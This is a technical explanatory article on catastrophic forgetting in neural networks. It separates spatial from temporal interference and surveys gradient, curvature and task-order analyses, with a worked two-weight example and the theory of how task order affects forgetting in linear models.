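# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: spatial interference, temporal interference and the role of shifting task distributions

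## What catastrophic forgetting is, and its two kinds of interference

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of performance on earlier tasks after a neural network trains on later ones. Older papers also call it catastrophic interference. Psychologists brought it to wide notice in 1989 and 1990, using small networks as models of human memory. It remains a central difficulty in continual learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with networks that must learn from new data over time. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) treats it as the extreme form of the "stability–plasticity" problem, which is how any memory system can stay sensitive to new input without letting that input destroy what is already stored.

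Two kinds of interference can cause catastrophic forgetting. Spatial interference, or crosstalk, occurs when tasks conflict because they use the same parts of the network. "Spatial" here refers to which connections and units a task uses. This interference can occur even when the network trains on all the tasks together. Temporal interference occurs when later training undoes what earlier training on different data achieved.

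### Weights, tasks and the order of training

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, for example the brightness of each point in an image, and the output layer holds the network's answer. Between them are hidden units, which neither the data nor the desired answer sets directly. Each connection between two units has a number called its weight, and everything the network has learned is stored in these weights. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce its activity.

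Training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, used a typical loss for the period:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is the actual value of an output unit and d the desired value, and the sum runs over all output units and all training examples. Gradient descent is the usual way to bring E down. For each weight w, the training program computes the slope ∂E/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

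Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all these slopes efficiently, starting at the outputs and working back through the layers. The slope for a whole data set is the sum of the slopes for its examples, so only the examples in the current training data affect the direction in which the weights move.

A task is a set of inputs with desired outputs, drawn from one data distribution, which determines how often each kind of input appears and with which desired output. A researcher can train a network on two tasks by mixing their data at random (joint training), or by training on the first and then the second, without returning to the first (sequential training). Joint training is standard practice, and it suits the way most networks learn. They use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the error from a few examples at a time,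 and Allred and Roy (2019) point out that this method requires samples drawn at random from the data. A system that learns from its surroundings while it operates cannot count on such samples, because it does not control the order of events.

### The first demonstrations

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on single-digit addition in two stages. It first learned the 17 sums that contain a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had thoroughly learned these, training moved to the 17 sums that contain a 2. French reports that within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials they were down to 1%, and by trial 15 the network answered none of the original sums correctly. The first trials on the twos badly disrupted even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets and had the same correct answers throughout.

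McCloskey and Cohen next compared a network with people. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then a second list that paired the same syllables with other adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent problem, with an added input that marked which list applied. People still remembered about half of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that left the network with almost none of it. When tested on the first list, the network tended to produce answers from the second. Using more or fewer hidden units, changing the learning rate, adding practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights all failed to solve the problem.

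In that experiment's control condition, the network trained on both lists together and learned all the pairs without difficulty. Some setting of the weights therefore worked for both lists, and gradient descent could find it, so the failure came from the order of training.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar result with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their own input. Ratcliff tested them on a standard recognition task, in which the subject studies items one after another and must later tell them from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. A single trial with new material could cause a significant loss, in large networks as well as small ones. The larger networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned singly, though the losses were still heavy. As learning went on, the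 networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or rose and fell, whereas people get better at this with more study.

Researchers had known for years that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks. According to McCloskey and Cohen, they had missed how severe the disturbance was, because earlier descriptions made it sound mild or easy to avoid.

French explains that these studies counted a network as remembering a pattern only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its original target, so a network could score zero while much of what it had learned was still in its weights. In a reply to McCloskey and Cohen, Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring the time a network needs to relearn the old material instead. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly, although later work found cases of deeper forgetting. Hetherington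 and Seidenberg also repeated the original simulations with slight changes to the training procedure, got very different results, and concluded that the problem was less general than McCloskey and Cohen had suggested. The 1989 figures are best read as showing how bad forgetting can get in a small network on a small problem, and are weak evidence of how bad it usually is.

### Where the two terms come from

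The idea of spatial interference follows from how backpropagation assigns blame to a hidden unit. In Plaut and Hinton's equations, the error signal that reaches hidden unit i is a sum over all the output units j that it feeds:

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ ∂E/∂xⱼ

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from the hidden unit to output j, and xⱼ is the total input to output j. Suppose one output would come closer to its target if the hidden unit were more active, and another if it were less active. The terms for these two outputs then have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the weights leading into the hidden unit move less than either output requires, or settle at a compromise. Bullinaria (2002), in *To Modularize or Not To Modularize?*, cites Plaut and Hinton for this point and writes that a hidden unit that feeds two or more outputs is likely to receive conflicting weight updates, so that the network performs worse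 than one with separate hidden units for each output.

The 1987 experiments support that only in part. Plaut and Hinton trained networks to associate 20 pairs of random binary patterns, each ten digits long. A network with ten hidden units, all connected to all ten outputs, needed an average of 212 sweeps through the data. A network with 100 hidden units in ten separate groups, one group per output, needed 141, but its advantage could have come from the additional units as well as from the separation. A third network had 100 hidden units that all served all ten outputs. It took 531 sweeps at the ordinary learning rate, but only 121 when Plaut and Hinton reduced the step size for connections into units with many incoming connections, which made it slightly faster than the separated network. The benefit of 90 additional units, some of which might detect something useful, seemed to outweigh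 the difficulty of adapting each one to "ten different masters". Every network reached a solution, so these figures measure only the speed of learning. They also concern several outputs within one task, while later usage extends the idea to whole tasks that share a network.

The early source for temporal interference is Sutton (1986), *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks*. Sutton's term is "cross-pattern interference", but the situation described is plainly temporal: a network has developed good features for one set of patterns, and then new patterns arrive. Ideally, the network would build the features it now needs from idle units and leave the useful ones alone, but gradient descent tends to do the reverse. Sutton considers an output unit that receives signals from three hidden units, A, B and C, through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10.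 The large weight on C suggests that C has become useful. It also means that, other things being equal, a change in the weights leading into C affects the loss ten times as much as the same change at B, and a hundred times as much as at A. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so when the new patterns arrive, it changes C the most and A hardly at all, even though A could change freely with almost no harm. This argument rests on the form of the gradient and was not tested by experiment, but it offers a reason why new learning should most disrupt the most useful parts of what a network already has.

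The two terms appear side by side in the literature on modular networks. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) described a design in which a gate divides the work among several "expert" subnetworks, so that two tasks can end up in different places. Bullinaria, listing the apparent advantages of that design, equates cross-talk with spatial interference and forgetting with temporal interference. It makes sense that one design should help with both. Separate experts do not have to reconcile conflicting error signals, and training on one task leaves the weights of the other's expert largely alone. (Bullinaria's own simulations nonetheless produced undivided networks that learned faster than modular ones.)

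Current papers more often call spatial interference "task interference", "gradient conflict" or "negative transfer", and temporal interference simply "forgetting". "Negative transfer" also has an older meaning, in which learning one thing makes the next harder to learn. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1994) uses it in that sense, and keeps "catastrophic interference" for new learning that undoes the old.

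### Measuring the two kinds separately

Both kinds of interference raise the loss on a task, so the final loss alone cannot tell them apart. Three training runs can. Take some task A and train a network on A alone, then train an identical network on A and the other tasks jointly, and a third on A first and the other tasks afterwards. Measure the loss on A at the end of each run. Then:

spatial gap = loss after joint training − loss when trained alone

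temporal gap = loss after sequential training − loss after joint training

The spatial and temporal gaps add up to the total difference in loss on A between a network trained only on A and one later trained on other tasks. Suppose, hypothetically, that the loss is 0.10 after training on A alone, 0.15 after joint training and 0.90 after sequential training. The spatial gap is then 0.05 and the temporal gap is 0.75. The spatial gap can be negative, because training on one task sometimes improves performance on another, so joint training can give a lower loss than training on A alone.

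McCloskey and Cohen's word-list experiment comes close to this design, with wrong answers counted instead of loss. After joint training, the network made almost no errors on the first list, so the spatial gap was close to zero. After sequential training, it got nearly everything on that list wrong, so the temporal gap was close to the maximum. But two short lists use little of a network's capacity, and the result may not hold for many large tasks that compete for the same units.

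The runs also need comparable amounts of training. Conflicting error signals can slow learning without preventing it, as in Plaut and Hinton's networks, so a joint run that stops too early will show a spatial gap that further training would have closed. Shared weights also contribute to the temporal gap, because if two tasks depended on entirely separate weights, training on one could not harm the other in any order. The temporal gap is the loss that appears when the data come in sequence, and it takes further evidence to determine how much of it is due to the change in the data and how much to the overlap that makes the change harmful.

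Forgetting is the loss of old skills as a network learns new tasks. Loss of plasticity, which can develop over long training on changing data, is a reduced ability to learn new tasks. A network may have either problem without the other.

The best remedy for forgetting depends on which kind of interference accounts for most of the loss in continual learning. A common claim is that the shift in the task distribution matters most, which would make the temporal gap larger than the spatial one. In that case, remedies should start with the order of the data, for instance by mixing old examples back in. But if conflict over shared weights already hurts performance substantially in joint training, reordering the data will not remove that conflict, and the network needs more capacity or a different architecture.

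## How earlier weights drift when training moves to a new task

When training moves from an old task A to a new task B, only the gradient of B's loss, L_B, determines the weight updates. Whether these updates harm task A depends on how they change its loss, L_A.

### One step on the new task

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Write g_A for the gradient of A's loss and g_B for the gradient of B's. A step on B changes the weights by −ε g_B, where ε is again the learning rate. If the step is small, A's loss changes by its slope for each weight times the distance that weight moves, added up over all the weights:

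change in L_A ≈ −ε (g_A · g_B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and a step on B also improves A, but if they point in opposing directions, the step makes A worse.

Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, measured how closely the gradients of the old and new tasks agreed in simulated electrical circuits, where the resistors' conductances serve as weights. Each circuit learned to turn two input patterns into output voltages of 1 and 0, then learned a second task with the same inputs but targets that could differ. When the second task was identical to the first, the gradients lined up and the circuit forgot nothing. When the targets were reversed, the gradients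 pointed in opposite directions and forgetting was greatest. Across a range of random second tasks, gradient agreement at the start of the new training had a correlation of −0.69 with forgetting. A cruder measure, the difference between the new task's two targets, had a stronger correlation of −0.94. A weaker correlation is expected for gradient agreement because a gradient describes the loss at one point and changes as the weights move.

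Now suppose that training on A has reached a minimum of A's loss. Every slope is zero there, so g_A = 0 and the first-order effect vanishes, whatever B's gradient may be. The damage comes from the next term of the expansion, which depends on curvature:

change in L_A ≈ ½ Δᵀ H_A Δ

Here Δ is the change in the weights, and H_A is the Hessian, a square table of numbers. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which A's slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Δᵀ H_A Δ is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the changes in its two weights. For a single step, Δ is −ε g_B, so the damage is proportional to the square of the learning rate and is usually tiny. But ten equal steps in the same direction move the weights ten times as far and do a hundred times the damage.

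These formulas are approximations for short distances. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives a version that is exact for any smooth loss and any length of training on B:

change in L_A = g_A · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H̄_A Δ

The gradient g_A is measured at the start of training on B, and H̄_A is A's curvature averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, with points near the start counting for more. If only the final layer of a network learns and the loss is the squared error, the curvature is the same everywhere and no averaging is needed. In 160 random pairs of such tasks, Störk's predicted and measured forgetting agreed to the limit of the computer's precision. In deep networks that trained all their layers, predictions from a fixed curvature were much poorer, with correlations as low as 0.2 to 0.4. Using the averaged curvature raised the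 correlation to 1.00 wherever Störk tried it. Because the formula has to hold, this result checks the estimation method more than it reveals anything about networks. The averaged curvature also depends on the final weights, so it can only explain forgetting after training on B has ended.

### Why some drift is harmless

Any change in the weights can be split into movements along perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Moving the weights a distance c along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss on task A by ½λc². Even a short movement along a steep direction, where λ is large, can therefore raise the loss substantially, while movement along a flat direction, where λ is zero, leaves it unchanged.

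In a linear model, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, the flat directions are easy to identify. They are perpendicular to all of A's inputs, so moving the weights along them doesn't change the output for any of those inputs. There can be many such directions. Störk split a set of handwritten digits into tasks with two digits each and passed the images through 300 fixed, random features. Each task depended appreciably on only about two of the 300 directions. When two tasks used separate directions, a network could learn B completely through A's flat directions, and A's loss stayed below 10⁻¹⁷. Flatness is less dependable in deep networks, because a direction that is flat near the old weights may become steep further away.

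Drift does not go in random directions. If it did, forgetting would be rare, because the weights have so much room to move harmlessly. In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) studied an image classifier, the language model GPT-2 and a network that imitated robot-arm movements, each trained on four tasks in sequence. They split each layer's weights into channels, each of which carries one pattern of input to one pattern of output with a certain strength. In an untrained layer, the strengths fall within a band predicted by random matrix theory. Training pushes a few of them outside it, and these outliers, which the paper calls the spectral edge, are a sign of learned structure.

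When Kallel and colleagues undid the part of a later task's weight change that involved the edge, the loss on earlier tasks fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Undoing changes that involved an equal number of ordinary channels helped much less, partly because the edge changes more. But when they scaled the two removals to the same size, removing the edge changes still generally helped earlier tasks more. In the layers they inspected most closely, the second task's inputs aligned with the upper edge 6.3 to 7.3 times as strongly as with ordinary channels, even before any training on that task.

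The next test was to block changes to the edge during training. In the image classifier, this reduced forgetting from 54% to 28% of what the network had gained by learning the earlier tasks, with little loss of performance on the new tasks. Blocking changes to an equal number of ordinary channels reduced forgetting only to 51%. In GPT-2, blocking changes to the edge reduced forgetting by only about a tenth, so most of the forgetting there must have come through directions that this method does not identify.

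Change was similarly concentrated in Ibrahim's circuits, where the 10% of resistors that changed most accounted for 77% of all the change during the second task. These tended to be the resistors that had carried the most current during the first task (a correlation of 0.89). This is a measured example of what Sutton argued in 1986, that gradient descent would disturb the most useful parts of a network first, although the system was very small and the tasks were deliberately opposed.

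### A worked example with two weights

The smallest useful example is a model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), whose output is w·x. Both weights start at zero. Each task has one input x and one target y, and its loss is ½(w·x − y)².

- Task A: x = (1, 0), y = 1
- Task B: x = (0.6, 0.8), y = 1.4

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use the fact that gradient descent on such a task, run to the end, stops at the nearest weights that solve it. For a task with one input, the new weights are

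w + (y − w·x) x / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input, which is 1 for both tasks here. Training on A therefore takes the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The model's output for B's input is then 0.6, which is 0.8 too low, so training on B adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64). The weights end at (1.48, 0.64). B is now exactly right, but the output for A is 1.48 instead of 1, and A's error has gone from 0 to 0.48.

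The curvature formula gives the same result. A's input has no second component, so A's loss is flat in w₂ and has a curvature of 1 in w₁. The movement of 0.64 in w₂ adds nothing to A's loss, although it is the larger of the two. The movement of 0.48 in w₁ adds ½ × 0.48² = 0.1152, which equals A's new loss.

Joint training solves both tasks at (1, 1), where the outputs are 1 for A and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for B. The spatial gap is therefore zero and the temporal gap is 0.1152, so all of A's loss after training on B comes from the order of training.

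The gradients in this example also change from agreement to conflict as the weights move, even though the tasks stay the same. At (0, 0), a step on either task increases w₁, and a step on B improves A. At (1, 0), A's gradient is zero. Once training on B has pushed w₁ past 1, a step on A would decrease w₁, while a step on B would still increase it.

A second round of training, on A and then on B, moves the weights to (1, 0.64) and then to (1.1728, 0.8704), which leaves an error of 0.1728 on A. Each further round multiplies this error by 0.36, a factor determined by the angle between the two inputs. At every stage, the weights get closer to (1, 1), which solves both tasks. Even the first move to B, which makes the model forget A, reduces the distance from 1 to 0.6. Evron and colleagues prove that this distance never grows when some setting of the weights solves every task, and their general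 theorems about task order build on this result.

### The restoring force

In joint training each step follows both gradients:

Δw = −ε (g_A + g_B)

Suppose joint training starts from weights that already solve A. At first g_A is zero and B alone moves the weights. As they leave A's minimum, A's gradient grows to roughly H_A Δ, and the step it adds points back towards the minimum. This pull is strong in directions where A's loss is steep and absent where it is flat, so the weights can still move where doing so does not harm A. Sequential training lacks this pull, so the weights keep moving until B's gradient reaches zero. In Ibrahim's reversed tasks, using circuits with 40 nodes, the rise in A's loss went from 0.21 to 0.52 to 0.78 as training on each task went from 300 steps to 1,000 to 3,000.

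Task A's gradient is zero when the weights already solve A, so even joint training should raise A's error before lowering it. In the two-weight example, joint training in very small steps from (1, 0) first raises w₁ to about 1.19. A's gradient on w₁ then outweighs B's, and w₁ returns to 1 while w₂ climbs to 1. A's error rises from 0 to 0.19 and falls back to 0.

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step, whereas earlier researchers had usually tested only at the end of each task. They found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply just after each switch and then at least partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap. One network learned 100 classes of images in 20 tasks, with stored examples of earlier classes mixed into the new data (replay). Its final accuracy averaged 32.9% across all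 tasks, but the lowest accuracy it reached on each earlier task during training averaged 0.5%. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, they also measured the gradient from the stored examples. It was close to zero at the switch and grew as the new task moved the weights, which suggests that the network partly relearns old tasks rather than retaining them throughout. Plain sequential training has no such gradient, and accuracy on old tasks drops severely soon after the switch.

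Other remedies have the same weakness. Some methods penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and others penalize changes in the network's outputs. Both penalties have zero slope until those weights or outputs change, and De Lange and colleagues found the temporary drop with both. They also found it with a method that corrects any step whose inner product with an old task's gradient is negative. The reason is less clear in that case, but one likely reason is that the method's rule is first-order, while the damage near a minimum is second-order.

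Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found that performance on old tasks dropped after a switch even when the network kept all its old data, so the drop can't be due only to a small store of examples that represents those tasks imperfectly. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in networks that learn by trial and error. Their tasks were three versions of a balancing problem that differed only in how the sensor readings were scrambled, and an extra input indicated the version. Networks could learn all three versions when trained on them together, but forgot earlier ones when trained on one after another. When the tasks arrived in turn but training continued on all the earlier ones, each of the four learning algorithms still showed a sharp fall in performance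 on the earlier tasks after at least one switch, followed by a recovery.

Pusch and colleagues then tested weights along the straight line between the networks before and after a task switch. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along that line, though it had dipped during training. Similarly, in the two-weight example, A's error is zero everywhere on the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), but gradient descent curves away from that line. Some of the temporary drop in performance therefore comes from the path training takes rather than from the final weights.

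Language models also show a drop and recovery. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports one when a general model trains further on medical text, and explains it by the same competition between two gradients. The evidence is indirect, because the paper measures the size of the weight updates, not which task they benefit. The balance of gradients may not fully explain the drop, since *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites work that found a stability gap even between tasks drawn from the same distribution.

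### Tasks that no weights can satisfy together

The worked example has a joint solution, but many pairs of tasks do not. Take a model with one weight and an input of 1, where task A has the target 1 and task B has the target −1. Joint training settles at w = 0, with an error of 1 on each task. Each task then has a loss of ½, compared with zero if trained alone, so the spatial gap is ½. This conflict is purely spatial because the gradients of A and B are equal and opposite at w = 0, and the restoring force can only hold the weight halfway between the two solutions.

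Training on A and then B moves the weight to 1 and then to −1. This solves B but leaves A with a loss of 2. The two tasks already conflict under joint training, and sequential training adds a temporal gap of 1½ to A's loss. It also doubles the total loss over the two tasks, from 1 to 2.

Störk proves that such a floor exists whenever two tasks depend on the same direction but require different values along it, and that it grows at least with the square of the difference between those values. Protecting the old task then only shifts the loss to the new one. In one simulated conflict, ordinary training on task B raised the loss on task A by 13.94. When Störk blocked every change that could affect A, the loss on A did not rise, but the same 13.94 remained as loss on B. Ibrahim's reversed tasks conflict in this way too. In a typical circuit, training on the second task raised the first task's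 loss from 0.081 to 0.494. An artificial spring that held the conductances near their old values cut average forgetting from 0.257 to 0.036 but raised the loss on the new task from 0.192 to 0.456.

Adding an input that identifies the task removes the conflict. Suppose the input is (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B, where the second number is the task label. The weights (0, 1) then give the required outputs, 1 for A and −1 for B. Sequential training reaches these weights without forgetting because the two inputs are perpendicular, so B's updates move the weights only along A's flat direction.

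The result is different if each task has its own label input, which is 1 when that task applies and 0 otherwise. The inputs are then (1, 1, 0) for A and (1, 0, 1) for B. Joint training again solves both tasks, with weights (0, 1, −1), so the label removes the spatial conflict. But a temporal conflict replaces it: because the two inputs still share their first component, training on A and then B leaves an error of 0.75 on A. Pusch and colleagues used this kind of label, and their networks could also learn all the tasks together but not in sequence.

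### Other sources of drift

B's gradient is the main thing that moves the weights, but other parts of ordinary training can add to the drift or enlarge it.

**Weight decay.** Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step to discourage overfitting:

w ← (1 − ελ) w − ε g_B

Here λ is the strength of the decay. If only A uses a weight, B's gradient for it is zero and nothing opposes the shrinkage. With ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight of 1 falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps on B. If training had still included A's data, A's gradient would have held the weight at about 0.91 in the two-weight model. Weight decay can thus cause forgetting even between tasks that share no weights.

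*Learning to Forget* (2026) explicitly adopts this view and treats decay as a way to control how much of the past each weight retains. Lehman and Stanley (2026) provide direct evidence in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained small networks to draw a butterfly, then repeatedly retrained them on one part of the picture and measured the damage to the rest. A penalty on large weights during retraining increased forgetting. They think this is probably because the easiest way to shrink the weights is to spoil the part of the picture that is no longer in the training data. The same penalty during the original training made no significant difference. In language models, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger decay during pretraining narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and on unseen text, which indicates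 that the models retained less of the particular text they had trained on. This kind of forgetting is milder than losing a task and is partly desirable.

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a few examples, so every step contains a random error, called gradient noise. Where B's loss is flat, nothing corrects these errors, and the weights follow a random walk whose average squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the noise reaches r directions in which A's curvature is 1, the expected damage to A after t steps is ½ε²σ²tr, where σ² is the variance of the noise in each direction. For methods that try to keep updates away from A's directions but identify those directions imperfectly, Störk derives a law of this form with an extra factor that shrinks to zero as the identification improves. The law describes how the damage grows, not how much of the forgetting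 in practice comes from noise. That share may often be small, because noise damages A only if it reaches A's directions, and in a linear model it stays within the directions that B's inputs span.

**Momentum and other stored state.** Many optimizers do not follow the current gradient alone. Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients:

v ← βv + g, then w ← w − εv

With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, a steady gradient eventually produces steps ten times as large as it would without momentum. Part of the accumulated gradient remains when training switches from task A to task B, so A's last gradients keep moving the weights for a while. If training on A has converged, this leftover is small, and momentum's larger effect is to speed up the weights' movement along B's gradient.

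Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four optimizers on small networks trained alternately on two pairs of handwritten digits. Lower momentum led to less forgetting. Plain gradient descent did best overall, and Adam, a popular optimizer that combines momentum with automatic scaling of the steps, did poorly. But the ranking depended on the measure. RMSProp, which scales the steps but has no momentum, kept the most accuracy on the first pair, while plain gradient descent relearned that pair fastest. The study varied the momentum setting for the whole of training, so its results do not isolate the effect of optimizer state carried over from one task to the next.

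Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which is very small once training on task A has converged. With Adam's usual settings, a steady new gradient after a long period of very small gradients can produce steps about six and a half times the normal size. Clearing the stored values at the switch would prevent this. Pusch and colleagues, who used Adam throughout, saw the temporary drop whether or not they cleared these values, so leftover state cannot be its only cause.

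A classifier's output layer usually has one unit per class and turns the units' scores into probabilities. For each example, training with the usual loss raises the score of the correct class and lowers the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability. When the new task's data contain only new classes, the old classes are never correct, so every example lowers their scores. The network may soon label nearly every input as a new class, even if its hidden layers still tell the old classes apart. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) describes this as classifier drift, in which updates for the new classes distort the boundaries between the old ones.

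Ashley and colleagues trained networks on pictures of clothing from four classes, two classes at a time. Accuracy on the first two classes fell below 0.1% with every optimizer. Random guessing among four classes would have scored 25%, so the networks must have been systematically mislabeling pictures from the first two classes, most likely as the classes they had just learned.

Störk's tests with a large pretrained image network also point to the output layer as a source of forgetting. Training adjusted only the output layer and a small set of added inputs. When all the tasks shared the same outputs, ordinary sequential training reached an accuracy of 0.416, and shielding the old tasks' directions raised this to 0.733 in a single run. When each class had its own output weights and the network had to choose only among the current task's classes, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average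 of 0.017 under ordinary training, and shielding brought no measurable benefit.

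## The view that shifting data is the main cause

The argument that shifting data causes forgetting rests on a comparison of two training runs. A network trained on several tasks with their data mixed at random learns them all, but an identical network trained on the same data one task at a time forgets the early tasks. The first run shows that the network is large enough, that the tasks are compatible and that gradient descent can find weights that suit them all. The second run differs only in the order of the data, so the order must cause the forgetting.

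Fusi (2021) makes this case in *Memory capacity of neural network models* using images of handwritten digits. A simple network that trains on all ten digits in random order can classify close to 100% of the images correctly. If the same images instead arrive in five sessions, with 0s and 1s in the first, 2s and 3s in the second, and so on, the network ends the last session accurate on 8s and 9s but close to chance on the other eight digits.

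Fusi attributes the loss to temporal correlations, meaning regularities in when each kind of example appears. In the first session, each image has a 50% chance of being a 0, and in later sessions no image is a 0. This simple pattern is enough to ruin the network's performance. Everyday experience contains similar patterns on many timescales. For example, a driver may have hours of daylight followed by hours of darkness, and months of clear roads before the snow. Fusi adds that people who learn to drive in snow do not forget how to drive on a clear street, so the effect of a shift must also depend on how the learner stores what it learns.

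### A theory in which only the order can do harm

With real images, it is hard to rule out that the tasks also conflict a little. Evron and colleagues exclude conflict in their 2022 theory by assuming that at least one setting of the weights, w*, solves every task. The model is linear, with d weights. Task m consists of a table X_m, with one input per row, and a list y_m of the targets for those inputs. Each task has fewer independent inputs than the model has weights, so infinitely many settings of the weights solve it.

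Training starts with all weights at zero and runs to the end on each task before the next begins. Gradient descent then stops at the nearest weights that solve the current task, as in the two-weight example, and for a task with any number of inputs these are

w_t = w_{t−1} + X_t⁺ (y_t − X_t w_{t−1})

Here w_t is the list of weights after the t-th task, and X_t⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X_t, a table that converts errors in the outputs into the smallest change in the weights that corrects them. Since w* solves the task, y_t equals X_t w*. Substituting this and subtracting w* from both sides gives

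w_t − w* = P_t (w_{t−1} − w*), where P_t = I − X_t⁺ X_t

and I is the table that leaves every vector unchanged. P_t is a projection. It removes the part of the remaining distance to w* that affects the outputs for task t, and keeps the rest. Geometrically, the solutions of each task form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through w*, and training moves the weights to the closest point on it. After k tasks,

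w_k − w* = P_k ⋯ P_2 P_1 (w_0 − w*)

Training on the full sequence of tasks is now represented by a product of projections, one per task. This product generally depends on the order of its factors, so in this theory the result of training generally depends on the order of the tasks.

Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average squared error of the final weights over all the tasks trained so far:

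F(k) = (1/k) Σ ‖X_t (w_k − w*)‖²

Each task's loss was zero when training on it ended, so all the loss in F(k) is due to forgetting. F(k) lies between 0 and 1 because the problem is scaled so that w* has length at most 1 and no task's inputs can magnify an error in the weights.

### Orders that cause forgetting and orders that prevent it

No projection can increase the distance to w*, but forgetting is still possible because the weights can rotate around w* while staying almost as far from it. In a model with two weights and tasks of one input each, each task's solutions form a line through w*. Suppose training has just solved the first task, leaving the weights at a distance of 1 from w*, and 90 more tasks follow, each with its line turned one degree further than the last. Each projection multiplies the distance by the cosine of one degree, about 0.99985, so after all 90 the distance is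 still 0.986. But the weights have rotated 90 degrees around w*, so their displacement from w* is now perpendicular to the first task's line. If that task's input has a length of 1, its squared error has risen from 0 to 0.97.

In this example the model keeps most of its accuracy on tasks near the end of the sequence. To raise the average forgetting, Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks close to the first one and use the rest to turn the weights away. With k tasks, each trained once, the worst possible forgetting is then at least 1 minus a constant times 1/√k. A long enough sequence can therefore destroy nearly everything the model has learned, even though w* solves every task and consecutive tasks differ only slightly.

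Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle rules this out. With two alternating tasks whose solutions form lines at an angle θ, forgetting after k fits is at most

½ c^(k−1) (1 − c), where c = cos² θ

A fit here means training on one task to the end. If the angle is tiny, c is close to 1 and the weights approach w* very slowly. But the two lines then almost coincide, so weights that solve one task nearly solve the other, and the factor 1 − c keeps forgetting small. Forgetting after ten fits cannot exceed about 0.019 at any angle.

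For three or more tasks in a cycle, the worst-case forgetting is at most

T² min(1/√k, d/k)

where T is the number of tasks and k, the number of fits, is greater than T². This tends to zero as training continues, so in the terms of the theory forgetting is not catastrophic. As a practical guarantee it is weak. With ten tasks, the first of the two bounds drops below 1, the largest forgetting possible, only after 10,000 fits, or a thousand rounds. Evron and colleagues also prove that the worst case is at least T²/(24ek), where e is about 2.718, and at that point this lower bound is only 0.00015. The true worst case could lie anywhere in between. A later bound of about T³/k would put it near 0.1.

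If each task is instead drawn at random from the collection, with repeats allowed, the expected forgetting is at most 9d/k. This bound no longer includes the number of tasks in the collection. The exact bound replaces d with d minus the average number of independent inputs per task.

Pythagoras' theorem explains why random order helps. Each fit moves the weights at right angles to the distance that remains, so

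‖w_{t−1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² + ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖²

The squared lengths of all the moves therefore add up to at most the squared starting distance, which is at most 1. Correcting a large error requires a large move, so the squared errors on the new tasks, each measured just before training on that task, also add up to at most 1. Their average over k tasks is at most 1/k, regardless of the order of the tasks.

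This holds even for the rotating sequence, where each new task began with a squared error of only about 0.0003. This low error did not protect old tasks, because the next task always resembled the one just learned. In a random order, the next task is drawn at random from the whole collection, so a model that does well on the next task on average must also do well on the old ones.

### Sharper results for random orders since 2025

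The argument from Pythagoras' theorem applies to the weights at a typical moment in training. Proving an equally good bound for the final weights was much harder. The 2022 bound grows with d, which makes it nearly useless for models with millions of weights.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed that dependence. They proved that fitting a whole task is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a different loss, which is half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solutions. This means results about stochastic gradient descent carry over to continual learning. Expected forgetting is at most a constant times 1/k^¼, however many weights or tasks there are.

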